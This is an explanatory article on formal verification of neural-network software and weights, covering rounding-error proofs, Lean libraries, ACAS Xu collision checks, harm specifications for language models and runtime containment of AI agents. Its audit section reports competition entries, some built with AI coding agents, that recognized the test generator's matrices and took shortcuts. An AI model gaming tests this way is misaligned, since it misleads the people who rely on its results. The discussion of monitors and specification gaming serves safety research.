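Rounding still occurs when the program converts weights and inputs to integers, and when it scales the results. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) therefore uses scaling factors that are powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it normally causes no rounding. But converting the weights changes the network, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically cover the converted version.

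In an older remedy from scientific computing, the program adds ordinary floating-point inputs into a very wide fixed-point number, about 2,100 bits for the full range of 64-bit values, and rounds only once at the end. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ is then 1 in every order. This takes more computation than ordinary addition, so it is easier to justify for a few important totals than for every sum in a network.

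The last option is to let the order vary and prove a bound that covers every possibility. The dot-product bound behind Murray's check holds in any order, and for a plain sum of n numbers it becomes

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × sum of the absolute values

For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, this is about 4, so the guaranteed range runs from about −3 to 5, which includes both 0 and 1.

A machine-checked proof covers every order of operations only if its theorem is stated for all orders, not just the order used by one loop. The error bound also needs the correct unit roundoff u for the hardware. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that different chips round intermediate results differently, so the rules for basic IEEE 754 operations may not describe every step.

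A bound that covers every order of operations can be much larger than the differences seen in practice. In one test, Thinking Machines multiplied the same row by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to about 2 billion, so with ordinary 32-bit rounding the bound on each result's error is about 500,000.

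## Network inference written in a proof assistant

Even without rounding errors, a proof about a network can fail to apply to the program that runs. Engineers usually train a network in one system, such as PyTorch, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to a verifier. If the export changes how the network pads its input or orders its arrays, the verifier proves something about a different network. *TorchLean*, released in February 2026, avoids this by defining the network inside Lean, so that the code that runs, the calculation of bounds and the theorems all refer to the same definition.

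### One definition, several kinds of number

TorchLean turns each network into a graph. Every node is an operation, such as a matrix product or ReLU, and every edge carries an array of numbers. The definition leaves open what a number is, so the same graph can run on real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals. Take a graph that computes (x + 1) − 1:

| Kind of number | Input | Result | Main use |
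|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻²⁵ | Stating theorems |
| 32-bit floating point | 2⁻²⁵ | 0 | Running the network |
| Interval with 32-bit endpoints | 0 to 2⁻²⁵ | 0 to 2⁻²³ | Bounding the output for many inputs at once |

The interval contains both the exact result and the rounded one because its endpoints round outwards.

TorchLean has two models of 32-bit arithmetic for proofs about rounding. The first calculates each operation exactly and then rounds, which suits proofs of error bounds. The second, IEEE32Exec, works on the bits themselves, includes infinities and "not a number", and can run as a program. The two models provably give the same values for the basic operations as long as every result is finite. A rounding bound proved in the first model therefore holds for a network that runs in the second.

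Running a network this way is extremely slow. In one test, one training step for a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can therefore also call fast routines, including ones written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. Each routine should agree with the corresponding formal operation, given conditions on array shapes, memory layout, rounding and the order of addition. Where the developers have tested this agreement but not proved it, TorchLean records it as an assumption.

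Readers have to trust Lean's kernel, its built-in floating-point numbers, these fast routines, and that IEEE32Exec matches the actual chip. For functions such as the exponential, TorchLean can also take rigorous bounds from an outside library, Arb/FLINT, whose results the kernel does not check.

### Theorems and certificates

TorchLean's main theorem about graphs is that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight affects the output, gives the exact derivative in real arithmetic for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. Nobody has to prove this again for a new network or new weights.

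For properties of particular weights, TorchLean uses certificates. An outside solver, which nobody needs to trust, searches for bounds on the network's outputs and writes them to a file. A checker in Lean then recalculates each step. The intended theorem has the form

checker accepts the certificate ⟹ the network has the property

On 30 robustness problems for a network that reads handwritten digits, Lean's own interval method proved none and its version of CROWN proved six. An outside solver certified 13, but a result from its GPU version becomes a TorchLean theorem only after the Lean checker replays the bounds. This replay uses Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed, so even the six proofs depend on arithmetic that the kernel cannot check. The networks are also small. In another example, the checker certified 318 of 360 images for a single-layer classifier, with each pixel allowed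 to change by up to 0.02.

### Proofs about the arithmetic itself

Three of TorchLean's developers later built *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a Lean library for the underlying arithmetic. It defines floating-point formats of any width and provides fast software for calculating with them. Each fast routine comes with a proof that it returns the same bits as a slower reference definition on every input, including infinities and signed zeros. Further theorems connect the reference definition to real arithmetic. For example, adding two numbers gives the exact sum, correctly rounded, provided the result is finite.

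The proofs cannot show that the reference definition matches IEEE 754 as others understand it. George and colleagues therefore compared their binary arithmetic with TestFloat, an independent test program, and found no differences in more than 102 million evaluations. Similar comparisons exposed bugs in SoftPosit, a library for a different number format. FloatLib's routines ran up to 116 times as fast as those of Universal, an unverified library. MPFR, a standard library for high-precision arithmetic, was faster than FloatLib for some binary calculations.

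One of FloatLib's examples uses numbers with 16 binary digits to compute a × x + b, where

a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹, b = −1

The exact product is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. A program that rounds this product to 1 before subtracting 1 returns 0, while a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, after the subtraction, returns −2⁻¹⁸. Chips offer both methods, so a theorem about a network layer has to state which one the layer uses.

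Another theorem, Sterbenz's lemma, shows that subtracting two positive numbers is exact if neither is more than twice the other. The lemma doesn't hold for software that replaces the smallest numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ − 2⁻¹²⁶ should be 2⁻¹²⁷, but such software returns 0.

Machine learning increasingly uses formats with 8 bits or fewer, which save memory and run faster. FLoPS, an earlier Lean project, formalizes P3109, an IEEE effort to standardize small formats for machine learning. P3109 describes a family of formats with adjustable parameters. FLoPS defines their arithmetic, implements it in programs and proves that the programs match the definitions. It also proves error bounds for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Suppose a format keeps four binary digits, so neighbouring numbers just above 16 are 2 apart. Ordinary rounding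 turns 16 + 0.5 back into 16, so a program that keeps adding 0.5 stays at 16. Stochastic rounding returns 18 a quarter of the time and 16 otherwise, so the average is correct.

In arithmetic with four binary digits, the unit roundoff is 1/16, and the usual error bound for a long dot product is useless. But programs often store the weights and inputs in a small format and add the products in 32-bit arithmetic. The product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight binary digits, which a 32-bit number holds exactly, so only the additions round, and the bound is as good as for any other 32-bit sum. The bound doesn't cover the error from converting the weights to the small format, which can change each weight by up to about 6%, because the theorem describes the network after conversion.

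### What holds for any weights

Several useful properties of inference code do not depend on what the network has learned. For each property, the right-hand column gives an example of a fault that the code could still have.

| Property | Conditions | Fault it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Array shapes match | Correctly declared shapes | Using a square weight matrix in place of its transpose |
| The program never reads or writes outside an array | A faithful model of the machine or a correct compiler | Reading the wrong entry of the right array |
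| No overflow | Limits on the sizes of weights and inputs | A result too inaccurate to use |
| A fast routine agrees with a reference to within a bound | Known rounding rules and no overflow | A mistake in the reference |
| Later tokens don't affect earlier outputs | No infinite or undefined values | Poor predictions |

TorchLean makes the shape part of each array's type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes before it runs. An array in TorchLean is a function defined only on valid positions, which makes an out-of-range access impossible to write. Neither guarantee extends to a CUDA routine that receives only a memory address.

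The dot product is the smallest useful example of an inference routine:

s = 0

for i = 0 to n − 1: s = s + w(i) × x(i)

Suppose n is at most 4,096, every weight w(i) is between −1 and 1, and every input x(i) is between −100 and 100. The bounds in *LAProof*, the Coq library behind Murray's robustness check, then lead to the following theorem for 32-bit arithmetic. The loop ends, it reads only valid entries, nothing overflows, and

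|s − exact dot product| ≤ 100.1

The bound is the largest possible sum of absolute values, 409,600, times 4,096 times the unit roundoff, plus a little extra for the smaller terms. It covers every set of weights in the range, so it is pessimistic for most of them. A bound computed from the actual sum of absolute values would usually be much smaller.

The ranges matter because s can overflow. If the program kept s in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, and every product were 100, s would overflow before the loop had added 700 of the 4,096 products.

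Suppose the routine is the final step of a spam filter that blocks a message when s is positive. Changing the sign of every weight makes the filter block ordinary mail and let spam through. The theorem still holds with the same bound, because the new weights are also between −1 and 1. Setting every weight to zero eliminates the rounding error, but the filter can then no longer distinguish spam from ordinary mail. A tighter bound would not help, because the theorem compares the program with the formula, and both contain the same bad weights.

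The same theorem helps when replacing slow code with fast code. A second routine that adds the products in another order also comes within 100.1 of the exact answer, so the two routines differ by at most 200.2. If someone has tested the network carefully with the slow routine, this bound limits how much each result can change with the fast one.

For attention, the fast routine also uses a different formula. Attention returns a weighted average of values, where a value with score a gets a weight proportional to eᵃ. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, reads the scores in blocks and keeps only running totals, along with the largest score so far. Suppose the scores are 2 and 5, and the values are v₁ and v₂. After the first score, the running totals are v₁ and 1. The second score is larger, so the routine multiplies both totals by e²⁻⁵ before adding the new terms:

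(e⁻³ × v₁ + v₂) / (e⁻³ + 1) = (e² × v₁ + e⁵ × v₂) / (e² + e⁵)

The right-hand side is the ordinary definition. TorchLean contains theorems that relate block-by-block attention to the plain formula in this way, for any scores and values. These theorems are about the specification, so bounding the rounding in each rescaling step would need a separate theorem, and the proofs do not cover the CUDA code.

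Subtracting the largest score also prevents overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁸⁹ rounds to infinity, so a direct calculation with a score of 89 divides infinity by infinity. After the subtraction, every exponent is zero or negative, so every exponential should be at most 1. This bound holds if the scores are finite and the exponential function never returns more than 1 for such inputs. Whether the function meets that condition depends on the mathematical library.

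Overflow is harder to rule out across a deep network because the output range of one layer becomes the input range of the next. With 4,096 inputs per layer and weights between −1 and 1, the proven limit on the size of the outputs can grow 4,096-fold at each layer. Starting from 100, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number at the eleventh layer. Many language models avoid this growth by dividing each list of numbers by its root-mean-square size before a layer. No entry in a list of 4,096 can then exceed 64, whatever the earlier layers produced, as long as the squares themselves don't overflow. A proof can therefore use 64 as the input limit for every such layer and needs only the range of the weights.

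Infinite values also matter for the last property in the table, which is that a language model does not use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. The usual code enforces this by giving later tokens a weight of zero. This works in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is "not a number", so an overflow at a later token can still corrupt an earlier output. A proof that the model ignores later tokens must therefore include a proof that nothing overflows, unless the code skips those tokens altogether.

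### How the cost of proof has changed

The string proof took several person-months. AI has since made very large proofs much faster to produce. Fountoulakis and colleagues mention two examples from pure mathematics. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. The company Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days and runs to about 43 million lines.

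Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test already had a small program that passes the input to the library, and the team turned the test's expected outcome into a theorem about every input.

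EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports theorems stating that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems cover 239 entry points. They apply to programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, in a model where each program has a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

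The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is more than 11,000 times the length of the string proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The comparison with the string proof makes the newer work look stronger than it is in one respect. Showing that a program doesn't crash corresponds to the string proof's safety statements, most of which automatic provers could already handle in 2011. The hard part of the string proof was showing that the answer was accurate, and a library that returned wrong answers without crashing would satisfy Anthropic's theorems. For one program, the Linux kernel's zlib code for handling compressed data, Claude also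 proved the stronger property that the code follows its published specification.

OpenNET reports that the work on existing tests also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote fixes, so some theorems apply to the corrected code, not the version people had been using. Claude could not prove the property for every target, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the rest. The proofs do not cover concurrent threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware, and other entry points may still have bugs.

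Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. It can also cover software that a proof about source code assumes is correct. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how random testing of a zlib program verified in Lean revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. A proof about the complete machine code, including the runtime, would have had to account for that overflow.

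Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library. This project also combined AI models with human experts. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and modelling the system. For numerical code, the audit of the QR competition shows how much can go wrong when only tests enforce a good specification.

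### An audit of AI-written matrix routines

QR factorization writes a matrix A as Q × R, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The competition's checker required every returned number to be finite and set two limits on the error. For an n × n matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, with sizes measured by a standard matrix norm, they were

size of (R − QᵀA) ≤ 20 × n × 2⁻²³ × size of A

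size of (QᵀQ − I) ≤ 100 × n × 2⁻²³

Qᵀ is the transpose of Q, and I is the identity matrix. If n is 1,024, the first limit is about 0.24% of the size of A and the second is about 0.012. These limits give a precise specification for any matrix, much as an error bound does for a dot product in a network.

The organizers checked each entry on 22 cases, then timed and checked it on 12 more. The winning entry ran 107 times as fast as Nvidia's standard routine. Some participants built their entries with AI coding agents. One participant who was new to QR factorization made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks, and another, also new to it, ran nearly 2,000 experiments in 15 days.

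All five leading entries passed these tests and then failed on new matrices from the same generator, as described at the start. The audit by Fountoulakis and colleagues also shows where they failed:

| Rank | Failures in 1,050 cases | Kinds of matrix affected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 9 |
| 2 | 46 | 2 |
| 3 | 327 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 357 | 10 |
| Standard routine | 0 | 0 |

The winning entry returned infinite or undefined numbers for every rank-deficient matrix (one where some columns are combinations of others) of size 32, 176 or 352. The standard method handles these matrices.

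More worryingly, four of the five entries contained code that recognized the special matrices the test generator produces. For batches of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, one entry checked four of them. If these matched the generator's pattern for nearly rank-deficient matrices, it processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The fourth-ranked entry used fast methods for some inputs and fell back on a standard routine for others. All three failures came from the fast methods.

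The competition's tests could catch some errors. The standard routine failed eight of the 12 timed cases when the auditors first rounded its inputs to a less precise 16-bit format. But the tests could not detect errors in branches they never reached. A proof of the two limits would have to cover every branch, including any written to recognize the tests, and it could not be completed if a branch skipped necessary columns.

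No such proof exists yet for these entries. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building the mathematics for it in their Lean library, VSCL, which includes material from all 28 chapters of Higham's standard textbook on rounding errors and parts of books on finite-volume methods, probability and optimization. They also propose a system called VERNA, which would use these theorems to choose test inputs and checks for a routine, though passing those tests would not prove the routine correct.

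Few people work on this side of the problem. The same researchers found 12,523 public code repositories created since January 2024 that mention Lean 4 or its main library, and only 140 of them combine Lean 4 with floating-point arithmetic or numerical analysis.

### Production language models

None of these projects has verified the inference code of a production language model. TorchLean comes closest in subject matter, with GPT-style models and a formal definition of attention, but its proofs don't cover its fast GPU routines. FloatLib verifies arithmetic implemented in software, while a production model uses the arithmetic built into the chips it runs on. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover compiled code but assume a single thread, while a GPU runs thousands at once.

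Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products, and known error bounds supply a specification for the routines that compute them. The obstacle is proving that the routines meet it, which would require a formal model of the graphics processor, including its many threads and exact rounding rules. The vendors' libraries would also have to come with proofs or be replaced by verified code.

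## Requirements for trained weights: aircraft collision avoidance and language models

Verifying the inference code would not check the weights. To check them, someone first has to write down what the trained network should do. Engineers have done this for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Nobody has done it for a general-purpose language model, and researchers disagree about whether it is possible.

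### Two requirements for ACAS Xu

The developers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory for many situations and stored the results in a table. The table is more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

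The networks don't have to match the table exactly, but the table makes it clear what advice to expect in many situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such expectations as exact conditions on inputs and outputs. Two of them are:

| | Head-on encounter | Large vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 42 of the 45 | The one for a previous "weak left" and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation |
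| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction to the intruder | Within 0.06 radians of straight ahead | −π to −0.75π radians (behind, to the right) |
| Intruder's relative heading | At least 3.10 radians (almost opposite) | −0.1 to 0.1 radians (almost the same) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second | 600 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second | 600 to 1,200 feet per second |
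| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score |
| Result | Holds for all 42 networks | Fails |

Reluplex searches for an input that meets the conditions but breaks the requirement. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Once the program chooses whether each one returns its input or zero, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard method (linear programming) can settle the question. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations is impossible, so Reluplex starts without choosing for any ReLU. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, and repairs these errors one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Often it had to split only about a tenth of them.

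Checking the head-on requirement took about 11 minutes per network. For the other requirement, Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours. The network's advice for the counterexample disagreed with the table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the developers planned to retrain the network. Because they could compare the network with the table, they could tell that the error was in the network rather than the requirement.

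In another case, the requirement was wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and much slower, but 35 of the 36 networks they tested did not meet this requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant, and the team later judged this behaviour acceptable.

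These proofs apply to the networks in exact arithmetic, and the checker, Reluplex, rounds its own calculations. It measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### From advice to collisions

The head-on requirement also has little to do with safety. It rules out absurd advice, but it applies when the aircraft are already too close for good advice to help. At the speeds in the table, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

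A requirement that the aircraft never collide has to cover the whole encounter, in which the network gives new advice every second and the aircraft responds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked this requirement for the same 45 networks. They made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

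Their program works backwards from every possible collision. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the necessary advice. It repeats this until no positions remain or it reaches an encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. It only has to run the networks, so it needs no theory of how rounding errors spread through their layers.

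The program found collisions within a minute, and they still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without the grid. In one, the aircraft had already moved out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the advice turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. These angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs to a network.

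Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, and it covers only the version with rounded inputs. They found another collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Simulation had been the usual test for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, about 17 collisions occurred in each batch. When they started at different altitudes, it took 14 batches on average to find one.

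*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) earlier verified whole encounters for two simplified systems. Both studies could state the real goal, avoiding collisions, because known equations describe how aircraft move, even though no equation describes the weights.

### Trying to specify "does not help with harm"

For a language model, a first attempt at a requirement might look like this:

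for every prompt x, if x asks for help with harm, then output(x) is a refusal

The language-model requirement has the same form as the ACAS Xu requirements, but those compare five numbers with fixed limits. Its condition must test whether a prompt asks for help with harm. A parent might ask "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" in order to store them safely, and someone else might ask the same question in order to hurt a neighbour. The prompt and the answer are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two can permit one case and forbid the other.

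A second attempt puts the consequences into the requirement:

probability that output(x) causes someone harm ≤ one in a million

Calculating this probability would require knowing who sends such prompts, what they do with the answers, and what they would have done without them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and conclude that the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. They also consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. Even people who have all the facts disagree about borderline cases of harm.

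A third attempt replaces harm with the score of a classifier H, another neural network:

H(x, output(x)) < 0.5 for every prompt x

This requirement is precise, and someone could in principle prove that a model meets it. But the weights of H define what counts as harm. If H gives a low score to dangerous instructions in a rare language, a model can output them and still meet the requirement. Training a model to satisfy H can make this problem worse, because the training rewards any answer that H wrongly accepts.

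A model that refuses every prompt meets all three requirements, so the specification must also define when the model should help, which is just as hard.

These problems don't arise with an equation. Anyone can check a proposed smooth solution by calculating its residual, and the result doesn't depend on who will use the solution.

### Robustness near one input

Without a full specification, one can still prove narrower properties. Local robustness, which Murray's check certifies for images, requires only that small changes to an input leave the result unchanged. For one test input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice stays the same if each input value changes by at most 0.025. They also found a change of at most 0.05 per value that alters the advice.

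Small changes are harder to define in text. "Can I take this medicine with water?" and "Can I take this medicine with alcohol?" differ by one word and may need opposite answers, while two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common. Verifiers usually avoid this problem by considering small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the words. But the lists within that small range may not represent any other real word, so the certificate may cover only one actual prompt.

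*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates of this kind to findings about the inner workings of small language models, on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Bounds normally loosen with each layer, but the normalization that helps rule out overflow also keeps these from growing with depth. The resulting limit is the same for every input, so it cannot show that a small change to the input has a small effect.

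### Proved accuracy on a defined task

A proof can cover every input if the task has a known right answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

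Their theorem has the form

accuracy ≥ C(weights)

where C is a calculation on the trained weights. Gross and colleagues prove on paper that the inequality holds for any weights in a network of this design. A newly trained network therefore needs no new proof, only a new run of C.

The simplest C runs the network on every input. A shorter one relies on how the trained networks work. Their single attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the networks then mostly copy whichever number has the most weight. Since attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of wrong numbers cannot cause an error if none of them could do so alone. To cover the input 50, 3, 17, 20, for example, it is enough to check inputs made only of 50, 20 and 3 and inputs made only of 50, 20 and 17. This greatly reduces the work, because far fewer inputs have at most three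 different values.

| Method | Average proved accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with simpler bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ in how they handle quantities that cancel. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (−y), where y is either 0 or 10. The answer is 0, but adding the separate minima gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because each minimum uses a different value of y. Gross and colleagues move the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before taking the minima, which gives 0. The string proof needed signed coefficients for a similar reason.

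The method in the second row also works on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

But simplifying the weights for a proof can make the bounds much weaker. In one version of the proof, a cruder bound on the error from simplifying a single matrix reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a serious obstacle in deep networks. Small errors may have no pattern that anyone understands, so the bound must cover the worst possible way they could add up. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues describe the extra rounding bounds it needs and cite *LAProof* among the tools that could provide them, but leave this to future work.

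Each of these proofs required people to study the network first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate that step with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers using one shared list of features. The proof compares the network with this description layer by layer, and errors accumulate across layers as they do over the time steps of the spring example. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds within single layers, but the bound for the whole model is too loose to guarantee anything.

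*BlockCert* (2025) proves a bound of the same form in Lean. For real language models, it has to assume limits on how much each part of the model can amplify errors, and it measures the new errors on sample inputs. Lean's kernel checks the formula but not these assumptions, and the paper does not claim a guarantee for every input.

Even a much better bound on a model's accuracy would require a definition of the right answer. Gross and colleagues had one because their task was finding the largest of four numbers, and they could also assume that every input was equally likely. Nobody has a formula for the right reply to an arbitrary prompt, or for how often people will send that prompt.

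### A verified fallback

Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove a property of the system around it. A small checker examines each action the network outputs. If the action might break the requirement, a simple backup takes over.

Suppose a network drives a cart towards a wall. The brakes can reduce the speed by b every second, so a cart at speed v needs v² / (2b) to stop. The checker allows an action only if

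distance left after the action ≥ (speed after the action)² / (2b)

Suppose the cart is 11 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, and its braking deceleration b is 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. The network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. That would leave the cart 9.99 metres from the wall when it needs 10.4 to stop, so the backup brakes instead. The cart then has 10.025 metres left and needs 9.025 to stop.

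If the cart can stop before the wall at the start of a step, it can still do so at the end, because either the action passed the check or the cart braked. By induction, the cart never hits the wall, whatever the network's weights are. In floating-point arithmetic, the checker should require slightly more distance to cover its own rounding errors, which are easy to bound for such a short formula. The proof also assumes that the brakes work, the measured distance is correct and the wall does not move. Aircraft are harder to protect this way because they cannot stop in flight.

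*Containment Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software. It verifies the software boundary that every action must cross. For example, a rule might allow an agent to delete files in only one folder, and the system would refuse any other deletion. The method covers only properties of the actions, their arguments and the state of the system, so it can stop an agent from sending an email to a forbidden address, but not from putting harmful advice in a permitted email. Its theorem applies to a mathematical model of the software, not to the Python program that runs.

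Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. For example, a limit of $1,000 per payment allows fifty payments of $1,000. The cart's checker avoids this problem because its condition guarantees that a safe action always remains available. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

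### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what AI systems do in the world, not only about their software. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a limit on the risk. Bak and Tran's study fits this pattern. The equations of flight are the world model, keeping the aircraft at least 500 feet apart is the specification, and the backwards search is the verifier.

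The guarantee is only as good as the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the proof can take this uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This gives 90% for 1,000 steps if ε is one in 10,000, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

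Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that the necessary models do not exist for the most worrying threats. Dickson argues that deciding whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence could produce a dangerous virus would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Data about the starting state would also be missing, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot, Dickson asks how a specification could define misinformation when a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

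Dickson also compares the proposal with an existing use of formal verification, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

Martinez Suñe objects that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because its specifications can include probabilities. This answers only part of Dickson's criticism, because a probability still has to come from a model. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something much narrower than the DNA example: a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, and a proof about that comparison requires no simulation of the body. But the machine wouldn't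 protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. This is difficult in the aircraft example. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, which real pilots may not do. A model that allowed every manoeuvre would cover real pilots, but a fast enough intruder could then force a collision, so no controller could be proved safe.

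Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the approach, which is meant partly for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone could write a specification against such exploitation, or a model of psychology that safely covers everyone. Another doubts much of the plan but thinks AI could help secure software. The AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, described earlier, have since supported the point about software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

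The larger claim remains untested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority and describes sound models of physical laws as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a research vision in which agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verification system has limits that more computing power cannot remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. This doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems, such as the ACAS Xu networks. For language models, the missing specification is the more immediate problem.

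### Specifications written by AI

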